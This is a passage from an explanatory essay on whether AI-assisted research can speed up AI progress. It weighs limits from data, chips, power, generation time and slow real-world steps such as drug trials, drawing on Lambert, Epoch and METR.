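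Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, makes a more practical version of this argument and calls the process "lossy" self-improvement. AI is good at improving one number that a computer can measure, but a useful model has to be good at many things, some of which are hard to measure. Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns, since they try similar ideas and compete for the same chips. If much of the benefit is lost along the way, that would explain why a reported twelvefold gain in personal productivity becomes a roughly twofold gain in the rate of progress. These losses weaken the loop, but progress could still accelerate if enough of the benefit remained.

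A more specific worry is that companies will run short of training data. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a token being a word or part of one. If training datasets kept growing as they had been, companies would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Since then, companies have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model can create its own data by attempting problems. This works well if a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program that has to pass a test. It works less well for a business plan or a medical treatment, which may take years to test.

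METR looked for limits on algorithms, data and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence that any of these would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as Anthropic provided more detail, and the public can't see most of the analysis. The finding also covers only a short period. A company might have enough chips and electricity on order for the next year and still run short in the following three.

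Progress can slow down even if no bottleneck stops it. In the growth equation, progress can continue forever while its percentage rate falls towards zero. So Thorstad and Lambert could both be right about the obstacles even if Anthropic's models keep improving throughout the year.

Generation time, the time it takes for a discovery made with one model to improve a later one, may matter more than any single shortage. The three unreleased models finished training within about four months, which suggests that researchers can start using a new model every month or two. But companies can prepare several models at once, so generation time may be much longer than the gap between releases. For a software loop, Ord's minimum is probably measured in months, which still allows large changes within a few years.

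### AI's complements and the car's

Like a better car, a better AI system depends on complements, but an AI company has more control over those it needs for research. Anthropic can rent more chips, hire people to write practice problems and move computing power from its customers to its researchers, while a car maker can't rebuild a city's streets. Anthropic can also give its staff a new model as soon as testing is over, so the model can start helping with research almost at once. A better car takes years to replace the old ones on the road.

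Some of these advantages work only once. If a company uses a fifth of its chips for research, it can quadruple that share by taking most of the rest from its customers. It can't do so again, and it loses the revenue that pays for new chips. A company can also outbid its rivals for chips, but the industry can't use more than the factories produce. Building a new factory or a large power station takes years. AI may help design both, but the construction would give that loop a much longer generation time than the software loop.

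While AI companies have enough chips, the history of the car is a poor guide to how fast they can improve their models. It becomes a better guide once software improvements depend on new hardware, because chips and power stations, like roads, take time to build however good their design.

Better AI models can also speed up research in other fields, but the steps they don't speed up limit the gain. If finding a new drug takes three years and testing it on patients takes seven, an AI that found the drug instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. A model a thousand times as capable couldn't cut it further unless it also changed the trials, because doctors would still have to wait to see whether patients got better.

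Better models could also help more trials succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so choosing candidates that succeed twice as often would produce twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials. Those drugs would still take seven years to test. An acceleration in AI research could therefore appear in a company's capability index years before it improved people's health. METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to the index and to well-specified tasks.
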